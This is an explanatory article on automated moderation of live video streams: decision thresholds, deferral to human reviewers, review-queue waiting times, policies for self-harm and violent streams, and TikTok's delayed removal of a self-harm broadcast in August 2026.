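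To see how review time matters, suppose a review counts as 1 unit of harm, wrongly cutting a stream counts as 100, and a violating stream does 10 units of harm a minute for 50 minutes if nobody stops it, so its total harm, H, is 500.

| Time until a reviewer acts | h | Send an alert above | Cut at once above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 20 | 0.2% | 82.5% |
| 20 minutes | 200 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 40 minutes | 400 | 1% | 19.8% |

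Slow review greatly reduces how certain a system must be to justify automatic action. The strict threshold flagged 160 streams for the rare violation, and 60 of them were violating. Cutting them all produces a loss of 10,000 units because it ends 100 harmless streams. Reviewing them all within two minutes produces a loss of 1,360. If review takes 20 minutes, the loss rises to 12,160, and automatic interruption becomes the better choice with the same classifier, even though most of the streams it ends are harmless.

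The low bar for alerts also explains why a platform might accept a queue in which 98% of alerts are false. If each review takes two minutes, checking all 5,090 streams flagged at the lenient threshold costs 6,890 units, while ignoring them costs 45,000.

W and H are hard to choose because there is no agreed way to weigh silencing a witness against leaving an assault on screen for another minute. If a platform assumes that wrongful cuts do little harm, the formula will support cutting. The formula also assigns no harm to a correct cut, which is wrong if the stream is the only link to someone who needs help.

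### The reject option and learning to defer

The idea of letting a machine give no answer is much older than content moderation. Chow (1957) designed a system to recognise printed characters and assigned separate weights to correct readings, errors and rejections, where a rejection meant that the machine gave no answer. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) set out an optimum rule for rejecting and related the error rate to the rejection rate.

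*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the classifier should output "yes" when p is above 1 − c, output "no" when p is below c, and reject anything in between. With c at 0.2, the thresholds are 0.8 and 0.2. The moderation rule above gives the same result if both kinds of error have a penalty of 1 and review is instant (W = H = 1, h = 0 and r = c). For live video, the rule must also count the harm that continues while the reviewer is deciding.

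Chow's rule assumes that p is known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for each class. A platform needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 83% of streams scoring 0.83 break the platform's content rule. The exact score matters less far from a threshold, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision if the threshold is 0.8.

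Raw scores can be badly calibrated for live traffic. If engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of violating and harmless clips, and it is well calibrated on that mixture, a score of 0.83 means an 83% chance that a clip violates the rule. In traffic where only 1% of streams violate the rule, a stream with the same score has a 4.7% chance of being a violation, and where 1 in 10,000 do, the chance is about 0.05%. A platform that treated the score as the actual probability would cut off streams that it should have sent for review or even left alone.

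Thresholds are also harder to adjust for newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained such models at Meta and reported in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* that the scores bunched near 0 and 1, because the reasoning often contained the conclusion before the model gave its answer. With few scores in between, moving the threshold changes few decisions. The researchers smoothed the scores by sampling several responses to the same question and combining the probabilities.

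Checking calibration takes labelled examples, and Liu and colleagues estimate that trained expert reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week. If a violation occurs in 1 stream in 10,000, a random sample would need about 300,000 streams to include 30 violations, and labelling them at 300 a week would take about 19 years. Platforms therefore have to oversample suspicious streams and correct for it afterwards, which makes estimates for rare violations less certain.

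The two-threshold rule also assumes that reviewers are always right. If they missed 10% of violations and wrongly cut 5% of harmless streams, the alert band with two-minute reviews would shrink at both ends, from 0.2–82.5% to 1.4–58%.

Research on "learning to defer" addresses this by modelling the reviewer as well as the classifier. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, if all errors are equally bad, software should hand over a case when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. If the classifier is 90% sure about a clip and reviewers get such clips right 85% of the time, the software should decide. If it is 70% sure about a satirical clip and reviewers get such clips right 95% of the time, a reviewer should decide. Chow's rule is the special case in which deferring always carries the same penalty.

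Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together, so the classifier can concentrate on cases that people find difficult. They criticise an earlier method from *Predict Responsibly* (2017) for not letting the model adapt to the expert this way.

People are not always more accurate than software. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of such systems, expects people to do better on satirical hate speech and self-harm content, where meaning depends on context. However, Meta claims that its AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If the company's figures are right, sending those cases to a person by default would be hard to justify on accuracy.

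### Alerts that delay other alerts

A fixed review cost ignores the delay each alert adds to the queue. When 5,000 false alerts arrive with 90 true ones, the true ones wait longer and h rises for all of them. Facebook worried that live-streamed video games could fill the queue with false reports of violence.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) takes the review queue into account when deciding how to handle each case. It interprets Meta's published practice as a system with two fixed thresholds, in which software removes clear violations and sends less certain cases to people. Fixed thresholds ignore how busy the reviewers are, so reviewers get more borderline cases than they can handle at some hours and have spare capacity at others.

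The rule estimates the harm expected over a post's lifetime if software alone decides how to handle it. It sends the post for review only if a weighted version of that estimate exceeds the delay this would cause other posts, which is estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. In a simulation where the number of available reviewers rose and fell, losses under this rule stayed close to the benchmark, whereas losses under rules that ignored the queue generally grew in proportion to how long posts stayed visible.

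The simulation assumed perfect reviewers, a known lifetime for each post and a constant rate of harm. A live stream can end at any moment, and its audience can multiply within minutes, so the exact rule would need changes before a platform could use it on live video. The argument for adjusting thresholds as the review queue changes doesn't depend on these assumptions.

Lykouris and Weng also found that a system that learns only from reviewed cases can overlook a harmful type of post. In another simulation, half the posts of one type were harmful, and they stayed visible for long periods. Of the other type, 95% were harmful, but they stayed visible for less time. When the rule selected posts only for the immediate benefit of reviewing them, it filled the queue with the first type. Reviewers never saw the second type, so the system never learned that nearly all of those posts were harmful.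 Lykouris and Weng solved this by reserving a place in the queue for a post whose label would improve later decisions.

### Precision and recall on Bluesky

A platform that reviews only what its software flags cannot measure recall, because nobody checks the rest. Outsiders could measure it on Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels and its stream of posts. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) audited Bluesky's 2025 labels in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*. The audit covers mainly text and image posts, and most of the labels hide a post or put a warning on it.

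The researchers judged 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, divided almost equally among nine harm labels, and agreed that 83.7% were harmful (the precision). They then judged 1,000 random posts and found 27 harmful ones. Bluesky had labelled 6 of those 27, a recall of 22.2%.

Neither number precisely measures the whole service. The random sample contained only 27 harmful posts, so the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from roughly 11% to 41%. The precision figure gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. Bluesky applied the "porn" label about 7.4 million times, and the researchers agreed with all 111 examples they checked. It applied "rude" about 220,000 times, and they agreed with 51% of the examples they checked. Weighting each label by how often it was applied raises overall precision to about 95%. The researchers also judged replies without seeing the conversation, which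 probably made some correct labels look wrong.

Labels that Bluesky applies mainly by software, such as those for sexual and graphic images, had a precision of 90.3% and caught 6 of the 10 harmful posts of those kinds in the random sample. Labels that rely more on people, such as those for threats and rudeness, had a precision of 75.5% and caught none of the other 17 harmful posts. Overall recall was therefore low largely because moderators had not labelled these posts, which a looser image threshold would not have caught.

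Labeling speed showed the same division. Most sexual and graphic labels appeared within seconds, but the median delay was 8.4 days for "rude" and 10.8 days for "threat", long after a live broadcast would have ended.

To find out why the automated part of Bluesky's moderation system missed harmful images, Singh and colleagues searched for unlabelled posts that resembled labelled ones and ran them through a reconstruction of the system. They found 36 harmful posts that both the original and the reconstruction had missed. In 22 of these, the image classifier detected signs of harm, but its score was below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught some of them, but the audit did not measure how many harmless posts it would also have flagged. Bluesky would need to know this before changing the threshold.

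## What can a classifier not tell from the stream itself?

Bluesky's image classifier missed some harmful posts because it scored them too low. Better models can reduce errors like these, which come from misreading the picture. But those models will still make errors when a rule depends on a fact that the picture does not contain, such as why someone is filming or whether the person on screen agreed to be filmed.

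If a careful person who watched the whole stream with the sound on, and knew nothing else about it, could say whether it breaks the rule, a good enough model could too. Otherwise, the platform needs other information, perhaps from the title, the viewers' comments or the account's history. A reviewer who sees only the same video lacks the same facts as the software, so human review helps in these cases only if the reviewer can find out more.

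### The Castile broadcast

On the evening of 6 July 2016, police shot Philando Castile during a traffic stop in Falcon Heights, Minnesota, and his girlfriend, Diamond Reynolds, streamed the aftermath on Facebook Live. The video was spreading fast when it disappeared from Facebook for an hour. Morris reported that some sources claimed police had removed it, while Facebook blamed an unspecified technical problem. CBS News' *Facebook rules reportedly allow livestreaming of self-harm* later counted the stream among socially important material that Facebook had removed and then restored.

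If Facebook's explanation was true, neither a classifier nor a reviewer misjudged the video. People had some reason to doubt it, since Facebook had previously admitted removing other controversial posts by mistake. The case is better known for the rule that followed it.

Facebook published its "context and degree" statement that Friday. By then, according to Business Insider's *Facebook on graphic violence in Live videos*, a second video was circulating, showing the gunfire in Dallas that killed five police officers. The statement named neither event. It described live video as a way "to document events or ask for help", and distinguished a witness from someone who used the same footage to mock or celebrate.

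A model could recognise every detail of Reynolds's video and still be unable to tell her broadcast from a celebratory copy by the picture alone. The words around the video may help. Meta's current rule, *Violent and Graphic Content*, bans "sadistic remarks", meaning captions or comments that express pleasure in suffering, about imagery that would otherwise stay up behind a warning screen. It makes exceptions for scenes of self-defence and medical care. The idea goes back at least to moderation guidelines leaked in May 2017. According to Fortune (2017), moderators were generally supposed to leave up videos of violent deaths, marked as disturbing, but remove violent imagery shared with "sadism and celebration".

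Nobody can observe a motive, so the rule uses an imperfect substitute, which is a remark that a model can detect, for example in a caption. Someone who enjoys the footage in silence breaks no rule, and a model may take a witness's bitter sarcasm literally. On a live stream, the revealing remark may also come ten minutes after the violence, when the platform has already had to decide.

### Nudity and violence that the rules allow

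The table applies the careful-viewer test to several cases in which a platform's decision could depend on context.

| Case | What the decision depends on | Could a careful viewer tell from the stream? |
|---|---|---|
| A pen or a cigarette | Which object it is | Yes |
| A kitchen knife | What the person is doing with it | Usually |
| A game or a real shooting | Whether the scene is fictional | Usually |
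| Sparring or an assault | Whether both people agreed to fight | Sometimes |
| Breastfeeding | What the picture shows | Yes |
| A nude protest | Whether it is a protest | Often, from speech and placards |
| Covert filming | Whether the person knew about the camera | Often not |
| A recorded death that a family wants removed | The family's request | No |

Several of these cases come from Meta's *Adult nudity and sexual activity*. The rule bans visible female nipples but makes exceptions for breastfeeding and protest. Meta also allows some nudity in medical settings, paintings, sculptures, and images of famine or war crimes, often with a label or an age limit. Software that flags a breastfeeding mother has misidentified the scene, but software that flags a silent nude protester may have identified everything visible correctly, only without the information that a protest was taking place.

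YouTube's *Nudity & Sexual Content Policy*, which also covers live streams, relies even more on purpose. It bans nudity "meant for sexual gratification" and may allow it for education, documentary, science or art. A documentary about breast cancer can show bare breasts, but a user may not post clips from it to arouse viewers. YouTube asks users to explain the context in the video, title and description. It also considers visible signs of purpose, including pose, camera focus, and whether sexual imagery is fleeting or prolonged. Such information is less useful during a broadcast, because a title written in advance cannot describe an unforeseen event and software cannot tell at the first frame how long an exposure will last.

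Visible signs can also be wrong in a predictable direction. Bickert (2017) explained in *Facebook's Community Standards* that Facebook had found digitally made nudes more likely to be pornographic than handmade ones, and had written its policy accordingly. Meta still treats digital images more strictly than photographs of paintings. A model that applies this distinction perfectly can still remove a digital artist's serious work, and only a change to the rule would prevent that.

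TikTok listed similar public-interest exceptions in a 2025 submission to Jersey's parliament. It said it might allow otherwise banned content that was documentary, educational, medical or scientific, satirical, artistic, or "counterspeech", which answers harmful speech. Software that has recognised what is on screen must still determine whether any of these exceptions applies. This helps explain why TikTok (2022) described its technology as better at detecting overt nudity than borderline material.

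There is a public dispute over whether AI can recognize when a knife is being used for violence. Lynda Ouazar, a TikTok moderator from 2022 to 2025, claimed in LBC's *TikTok whistleblower warns AI moderation risks a 'generation’s mental health'* that AI could not distinguish someone holding a knife to commit a crime from someone cooking. She had compared AI and human decisions every week as part of her job, and said the AI improved very slowly. Ali Law, TikTok's director of public policy for Northern Europe, had argued in 2025 that older models could identify a knife and newer ones could also distinguish a cooking video from a violent encounter.

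LBC reports no error rates from Ouazar or Law, and both have a stake in the answer, since Ouazar is taking legal action against TikTok and Law was defending job cuts. Law's claim is plausible for most cooking streams, because the chopping board and the food are in the picture. It is less plausible for someone who stands silently in a kitchen holding a knife, because the decision then depends on what that person means to do next.

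A classifier that mistakes fiction for reality can trigger the wrong penalty. Meta limits fictional scenes of violent death to adults, but removes the most graphic videos of real people unless they have a medical context. It could therefore remove a stream of a photorealistic game that it should only have restricted to adults. On-screen scores and menus will often show that a stream is a game, and a better model should detect them. A fight in a garage may be harder for both people and software to judge, because sparring between training partners can look much like a real fight between strangers for the first half-minute.

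Other parts of Meta's violence rule depend on facts that no model could find in the footage. The company removes a video of someone's violent death if a relative asks and an official record, a media report or a trusted partner confirms the death. It also bans live streams of executions but allows recordings of them behind a warning screen. If someone plays an old recording into a new stream, the picture alone may not show which part of the rule applies, but comparing it with earlier copies could reveal this.

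### Why a platform might leave a self-harm stream running

For most violations, the main reason to delay interrupting a stream is that the software may be wrong, but with self-harm there is a reason to delay even when it is right, because the stream may be the best way to find the person or talk to them.

Facebook adopted this reasoning in 2017. Bickert wrote that experts in self-harm had advised the company that it could be better to leave a live video running, so that people could get help, and to take it down afterwards to prevent copycats. Under the leaked guidelines, as CBS News quoted them, people could stream "as long as they are engaging with viewers", and moderators should remove the video once there was no longer a chance to help, unless it was newsworthy. Facebook could not confirm that the documents were authentic, but they are consistent with Bickert's public account of the advice.

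A case in Georgia that May shows how a running stream can help. A 15-year-old streamed a suicide attempt that only her Facebook friends could see. According to *Suicide online* (Martin, 2017), a viewer called the emergency services. A sheriff's sergeant then called her own nephew, a Facebook friend of the girl, who watched the video and told her it was not a prank. The girl's school supplied three possible addresses, and deputies went to all three and found the girl alive.

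A classifier might have flagged the stream, but the deputies also needed to know whether the girl was serious and where she was. They learned both from people who knew her, one of whom could check the stream because it was still running. In another case the previous month, Facebook chose to keep a video up and police used it to communicate with the person, Mark Zuckerberg told investors.

Help does not always arrive in time. Scientific American's *Can Facebook’s Machine-Learning Algorithms Accurately Predict Suicide?* describes a 14-year-old in the Miami area who streamed for two hours before her death in January 2017. A friend who saw the video alerted police, but they could not save her. These cases cannot show how often leaving a stream running leads to a rescue, because nobody knows what would have happened if Facebook had ended each stream early.

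The cost comparison in the previous section left out the lost chance of rescue. If the harm from that loss is C, cutting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p)W + pC, and it is cheaper than review only when:

p(W + h − C) > W − r

If a wrongful cut is worse than a review, no probability satisfies this condition once C reaches r + h. In the earlier example, r + h was 21 units with a two-minute review. If the lost chance of rescue counts for more than 21 units, the platform should not cut automatically, even when it is certain what the stream shows. A 40-minute review raises r + h to 401 units. The argument for waiting therefore depends on someone reviewing the alert quickly and being able to send help.

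### How Facebook looked for people at risk

In March 2017 Facebook added suicide-prevention tools to Facebook Live. *Building a Safer Community With New Suicide Prevention Tools* (Callison-Burch, Guadagno and Davis, 2017) describes how viewers could contact the broadcaster directly or report the video, and would receive advice on how to help. The broadcaster would see on-screen suggestions, such as contacting a friend or a helpline. Facebook also began a limited test in the United States of software that searched posts for suicidal thoughts, even if nobody had reported them.

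By November the software covered live video, and Facebook was starting to use it in other countries, though not in the European Union. *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (Rosen, 2017) listed the text of posts and comments among the software's signals. Comments such as "Are you ok?" and "Can I help?" could be strong evidence that someone was in danger. The software alerted a team trained to handle such reports, and team members sometimes called local authorities (Fortune, 2017).

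Comments give the software information that the picture may lack, because friends can notice that someone is behaving unusually. But a stream with no viewers produces no comments, and viewers may take several minutes to become worried enough to write. Ending the stream early would also stop the comments. Facebook gave its reviewers a tool that showed the points in a video where comments, reactions and user reports increased.

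Rosen reported that within a month, the software's alerts had led to more than 100 wellness checks, in which first responders visit someone who may be at risk. He also said that reports the software marked as urgent reached local authorities twice as quickly as others. Both figures combine live video with ordinary posts. The first does not show how many of the people were in danger, and the second could be partly due to the software selecting the clearest cases.

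### What the rules say in 2026

Meta's policy in *Suicide, Self-Injury, and Eating Disorders* is still to leave a stream up for as long as possible while someone is talking about an intention to attempt suicide, on the reasoning that the longer they talk to the camera, the more opportunity a friend or relative has to call the emergency services. Meta will stop the stream when the threat becomes an attempt, to protect viewers. It also says it will contact the emergency services itself if it identifies someone at immediate risk.

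Today's rule appears to require ending a stream earlier than the leaked 2017 guidelines did. The Georgia stream already showed an attempt, so today's rule would have required ending it, possibly before the sergeant's nephew could look. The software or reviewer must also recognise when a threat becomes an attempt. The picture may show this clearly, or the person may have moved out of view.

Another part of Meta's rule allows only adults to view spoken admissions of suicidal thoughts. That protects children from distressing material, but if Meta applies it to live streams, it could prevent a teenage broadcaster's school friends from watching. Those friends may be the people most likely to recognise the danger and know where the teenager is.

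YouTube's published rule gives less support for waiting before ending a stream. Its *Suicide, self-harm, and eating disorders policy* covers live streams and bans videos showing the lead-up to a suicide, or an attempt, "without sufficient context". YouTube tells viewers who believe someone is in danger to contact the emergency services and flag the video, but the policy has no instruction to keep a stream running so that viewers can help. YouTube's reviewers may still wait in practice.

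Together, TikTok's older rules called for closing a stream at the stage when Meta would leave it up. TikTok (2024) banned people from sharing plans for suicide or self-harm, and its *Accounts and Features* (2024) warned that a violation would end a live session in progress. TikTok also said that it might contact the emergency services. The policy tracker ConductAtlas recorded a summary of the self-harm rule that took effect in September 2025. The summary mentions showing, promoting and giving instructions for suicide or self-harm, but not sharing plans. TikTok then announced new guidelines for 24 September 2026, according to toolongdidntread's *Community Guidelines* (2026), so the older wording is a poor guide to its present rule.

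### The case for ending the stream sooner

Leaving a stream up exposes people who did not choose to see it and cannot help. Some may be children, and some may be at risk themselves. In its 2017 guidelines, Facebook acknowledged a "contagion risk", the risk that seeing a suicide will make some viewers more likely to consider it. Facebook weighed this against the broadcaster's safety, which it put first for as long as a rescue seemed possible. Vice reported that journalists, media ethicists and mental health experts questioned many of the leaked guidelines, including this one.

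The balance depends partly on who is watching. If twenty friends are watching, several may know the person's address. If a recommendation system has sent the stream to 50,000 strangers, most of them can do little beyond reporting it, and more viewers may be harmed. The experts' general advice to wait could be right for the first audience but wrong for the second, and neither Bickert nor Meta's current rule cites a study to support it.

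Letting a stream run and taking it down afterwards is less effective because viewers can record it and post it again. LBC found hundreds of versions of one August 2026 self-harm broadcast still on TikTok three weeks later. Cutting the stream sooner would leave less footage to copy, though it would not affect what viewers had already recorded.

A platform could stop recommending the stream to strangers and disable the recording, but keep the stream open to friends, reviewers and emergency workers. This would reduce the harm to viewers without breaking contact with the broadcaster. It would fail if the only person able to help was a stranger, or if the broadcaster had no friends on the platform.

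### What an appeal cannot restore

Appeals work well for content that is just as useful after a delay. CBS News mentions that Facebook removed a famous Vietnam War photograph because it included child nudity, and later restored it. People lost access for a time, but the photograph itself was unchanged.

Suppose instead that software wrongly ends a protest stream after ten minutes, and the broadcaster wins an appeal the next day. The platform can restore the ten-minute recording and withdraw any penalty. Withdrawing the penalty matters on YouTube, for example, where three strikes within 90 days can end a channel. But the platform never received video of the rest of the protest, so that footage is lost unless the broadcaster's phone or someone else recorded it. The appeal also comes too late for viewers who might have joined the protest or called for help.

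Facebook could restore the Castile video after an hour because a recording existed. If software had ended Reynolds's stream in its first minute, Facebook would have had at most a minute of video to restore. The loss could be greater for someone in a suicidal crisis, because ending the stream can cut off a friend who is talking to them, and restoring it later would not undo that interruption.

Supporters of faster interruption can fairly reply that the harm from a late decision is just as irreversible. Viewers cannot unsee an assault, and a platform cannot retrieve every copy of the footage or undo an act it inspired. Irreversibility alone therefore cannot show that waiting is safer.

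When a classifier can't tell what is happening from the stream alone, platforms have a reason to use measures they can undo while they look for the missing fact. They could blur a suspected assault for the public while a reviewer watches the unblurred video. On a self-harm stream, they could hide the video from strangers but leave the sound and comments open to friends. Even these measures can do harm if the software is wrong, since a blurred picture could stop a viewer from recognising the street where someone needs help.

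## How does an alert reach a human reviewer, and what can go wrong there?

Blurring a suspicious stream or hiding it from strangers gives a reviewer time to look, but only helps if the alert reaches someone who can act on it. The alert first joins a queue, then appears on a reviewer's screen with the information the platform chooses to show. A fault at any point can leave a stream running after software has correctly flagged it. TikTok says this happened with a self-harm broadcast in August 2026.

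### Which alert comes first

Platforms rank alerts because a reviewer who opened them in order of arrival might look at a swimming lesson while a suicide threat waited. They can rank by the severity of the suspected violation, the software's confidence, the number of viewers and the number of user reports.

Companies have only partly described how they rank alerts and user reports for review. Facebook gave priority to live video and marked some self-harm reports as urgent, but it did not explain in its statements how it weighed severity against audience size. Twitch's response times cover user reports and don't show how long alerts from software waited. YouTube doesn't explain in its self-harm policy where a viewer's flag goes in the queue.

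The choice of formula can change which stream a reviewer sees first. In this illustration, expected harm is the chance of a violation multiplied by the combined harm it would do to the broadcaster and the viewers.

| Alert | Chance of a violation | Viewers | Harm per viewer | Harm to broadcaster | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm threat | 30% | 40 | 5 | 1,000 | 360 |
| Nudity | 95% | 2,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 190 |
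| Swimming lesson | 5% | 25 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The nudity alert would come first if the platform ranked alerts by confidence or audience size. It would also come first if the platform counted only harm to viewers, because the self-harm threat would then score 60. The self-harm threat comes first only when the formula also counts harm to the person on camera, who is in the same danger whether 40 people are watching or none.

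User reports are useful evidence, but a platform has to combine those about the same stream. Users reported the August 2026 broadcast thousands of times, according to LBC. If a platform queued 2,000 reports of one stream separately and each took 30 seconds to review, reviewing them all would take almost 17 hours. Merging them into one entry avoids this, and the platform can move that entry up the queue based on the number of reports. An organised group could exploit such a rule by reporting a harmless stream many times. If the system only alerts reviewers and doesn't remove streams automatically, the harmless stream would stay up, but other alerts would wait longer.

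### Why a small rise in alerts causes a long wait

Call centres use a formula called Erlang C to work out how long callers will wait for a given number of staff, and it applies equally well to alerts. Let s be the average review time, c the number of reviewers, and a the workload, which is the number of alerts arriving during one average review. The chance that an alert has to wait is:

P = A/(A + 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!), where A = (a^c/c!) × c/(c − a)

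and the mean wait, counting alerts that don't wait at all, is:

mean wait = P × s/(c − a)

Suppose three reviewers receive 300 alerts an hour and spend 30 seconds on each. Then a is 2.5, A is about 15.6 and the other terms add up to about 6.6, so P is 70%. The mean wait is 0.70 × 30/0.5, or about 42 seconds. The table compares this with three other cases.

| Alerts an hour | Reviewers | Time per review | Mean wait | Alerts waiting over 2 minutes |
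|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 30 seconds | 42 seconds | 10% |
| 345 | 3 | 30 seconds | 3 minutes 41 seconds | 56% |
| 300 | 4 | 30 seconds | 6 seconds | Under 0.1% |
| 300 | 3 | 35 seconds | 6 minutes 38 seconds | 71% |

A 15% rise in alerts, from 300 to 345 an hour, makes the wait five times as long because it uses up most of the team's spare capacity. Three reviewers can handle 360 alerts an hour, so their spare capacity falls from 60 alerts an hour to 15. Spending five more seconds on each review lengthens the wait even more, but hard cases need that time. At 36 seconds per review, the team's capacity would only match the average of 300 alerts an hour, and the queue would keep growing.

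Ranking alerts by urgency can shorten the wait for urgent ones. If one alert in ten is urgent in the 345-alert case, and reviewers always take those first, urgent alerts wait about 10 seconds on average. The others wait 4 minutes 5 seconds, 24 seconds longer than without ranking. But a suicide threat that the software ranked as ordinary would also wait about 4 minutes on average.

Erlang C assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate and that review times vary in a particular random way. Real alerts can arrive in bursts, for example when many people stream the same event, and reviewers take breaks. Both make waits longer. Some streams end while their alerts are waiting, which shortens the queue, but no reviewer saw them in time. These waits add to the detection time, which averaged 37 seconds in the earlier example with one thumbnail a minute.

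### What the reviewer sees

On the AWS page described earlier, a moderator sees a warning and can dismiss it or stop the stream. A large platform may also let moderators warn the broadcaster, restrict the audience or pass the case to a specialist, as Facebook did with possible suicides.

A reviewer who opens a live alert needs to see both the flagged moment and the current stream, because the scene may have changed since the software flagged it. Someone who opens an alert three minutes late and sees an empty room can't judge it without replaying the flagged moment, but they may miss what is happening now while they watch the replay. A useful review screen would show the replay and the live stream at the same time.

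Researchers have tested tools that point reviewers to the moments most likely to break a rule, though on recordings rather than live streams. *VideoModerator* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes one for streams in which people sell products. The tool colours the parts of the timeline it rates as risky, groups similar frames so the reviewer can skim them, and shows when the broadcaster said particular risky words. The reviewer can click any of these to jump to that moment.

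Before building the full tool, the researchers gave 80 professional moderators the coloured timeline alone for five working days. They checked the moderators' decisions against a second review of a 10% sample. Compared with the company's past figures, the moderators reviewed 22.1% more videos in the same time and missed 81% fewer violating ones. No group used the old screen that week, so some of the improvement could have come from an easier batch of videos or from the moderators knowing they were being measured.

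Twelve volunteers, two of whom had held moderation-related jobs, tested the full tool in a laboratory. They took an average of 32.5 seconds per video and labelled 72% correctly, compared with 39.6 seconds and 62% on an ordinary review screen. The videos averaged 8.6 minutes, so the volunteers judged most of them from a small part of the footage. The choice of which part to watch was therefore very important, and the tool's software strongly influenced it.

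At 345 alerts an hour, a 22.1% gain in speed would cut a 30-second review to about 24.6 seconds and the mean wait from 3 minutes 41 seconds to about 24 seconds. Tang and colleagues tested only streams that had ended, so it is unknown whether reviewers would gain as much on live video.

*A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues at Google, 2022) describes reviewers on a large video platform who had hundreds of detailed policies to remember and too little time to watch each video in full. The researchers gave them "hints", software predictions of where a violation occurred and which policy it broke.

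An early version drew the software's scores as a line graph under the video, and reviewers could jump to the peaks. This version covered only seven policies because too many lines would have cluttered the screen. The next version covered 18 policies. It marked likely violations as segments on the timeline, ranked them by score and severity, and showed only the top few, which reviewers could accept or reject.

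To measure the effect, two ordinary reviewers and one expert judged each video separately, and the researchers treated the expert's decision as correct. These were everyday videos from the platform, not live streams. All the changes in the table are relative, so a 10% gain would raise precision from 50% to 55%.

| Comparison | Change in precision | Change in recall | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line graphs against no hints | +9.8% | +1.4% | 3,456 |
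| Segments added, against line graphs alone | +10.0% | +5.6% | 2,914 |

Recall for violence rose by 35% when hints covered nine violence policies instead of two. Line graphs also shortened reviews of violating videos by 14% when the video was longer than ten minutes, and by 20% when it was longer than half an hour. Adding segments lengthened reviews by 3%, but reviewers marked 24% more violations per video. Deodhar and colleagues didn't publish starting values for precision or recall, so readers can't tell how many violations reviewers still missed.

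Both tools are older than current models, which can explain in words what they have found. ByteDance's UNIVID, for example, writes video descriptions that could save reviewers time. But it missed almost half of the rule-breaking details in tests, so reviewers could not rely on the descriptions alone.

### The TikTok broadcast of 4 August 2026

On the evening of Tuesday 4 August, Perez Hilton, an American celebrity blogger, appeared to harm himself during a TikTok live stream from his home in the Miami area. Several viewers called the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office. Deputies found the house, spoke to relatives there and learned he was alone inside, according to Fox Business' *TikTok says moderator error delayed removal of Perez Hilton's livestream*. Rescuers took him to hospital, and his family later said he could communicate.

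TikTok said the next day that its automated system had flagged the stream minutes after it began and that its US moderation team had received it for review (Ray, 2026, *TikTok Explains Delay in Removing Perez Hilton’s Self-Harm Livestream*). It said a "moderator error" then delayed the removal. TikTok told Fox Business that it had alerted the police immediately, removed several later streams within 90 seconds and banned the account.

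TikTok would not explain to WIRED what the error involved, according to Thred's *How TikTok failed to take down Perez Hilton’s livestream*. But LBC, citing Vanity Fair, reports that a TikTok spokesperson said the moderator saw an "error" message while trying to take the stream down.

This detail changes the meaning of "moderator error". If the moderator misjudged the stream or chose the wrong option, better training or a second reviewer might have helped. If the moderator made the right decision and the system failed to carry it out, the fault lay mainly in the software, and TikTok would need a backup way to end a stream. The moderator could also have caused the message by doing something wrong. TikTok hasn't published enough to show which of these happened, so calling it a moderator's error may blame someone who did the job correctly. Martha Dark, co-founder of the legal campaign group Foxglove,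 complained to LBC that TikTok credited AI for its successes but blamed an individual moderator for this failure.

The reports also differ on how long the stream ran. TikTok put it at around 15 minutes, as did Wells (2026) in *TikTok blames 'error' that allowed Perez Hilton livestream to continue*. Star Observer's *TikTok Blames “moderator error” After Disturbing Perez Hilton Livestream* gives 15 to 20 minutes, while TMZ's *Perez Hilton* (2026) mentions reports of half an hour. Hindustan Times' *Perez Hilton update* adds that the video stayed on the platform for almost an hour after the broadcast ended. Some people may have found it then and thought it was still live, which could explain the longer estimates.

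It is also unclear when TikTok contacted the police. Thred reports that it did so shortly after the software flagged the stream, but Hindustan Times says it was immediately after the stream ended. Both cite TikTok's statement to WIRED. These times could be more than ten minutes apart, long enough to matter in an emergency. WSVN's *TikTok explains delay in removal of livestream showing Perez Hilton self harm* reports that the sheriff's office had already received several calls from viewers by the time the stream went down. The delay exposed thousands of people to the broadcast, but some of them called for help. TikTok did not claim that it had left the stream up to let viewers get help.

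Detection was probably not the main cause of the delay. If the software flagged the stream within, say, three minutes, about 12 of the 15 minutes came afterwards. TikTok has not said how much of that time was spent waiting in the queue, reviewing the stream or dealing with the error, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the queue was part of the problem. The 90-second removals show that TikTok could act quickly once it knew about the account, but those decisions were easier because a new stream from someone who had just harmed himself on camera was far more likely to break the rules than a random one. Thred reports that the same error delayed the block on his account, which may be why he could start another stream.

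Copies then went through review too. Lynda Ouazar, the former TikTok moderator who has criticised its use of AI, reported one on 19 August. An hour later, TikTok replied that it had found no violations, she told LBC. It isn't known whether a person or software made that decision.

### Too many false alerts, or too much trust in them

Reviewers can make mistakes even when the queue is short and the review tool works properly. One cause is alert fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from handling a long run of false alerts. In the earlier example of a rare violation, the lenient threshold produced 90 true flags and about 5,000 false ones. A reviewer handling 100 of these an hour would find a real violation about once every 34 minutes and dismiss more than 50 harmless streams in between.

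A reviewer who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 98% of the time, so a platform that measured only accuracy might not notice. To detect this, the platform could add recordings of known violations to the queue and count how many reviewers catch.

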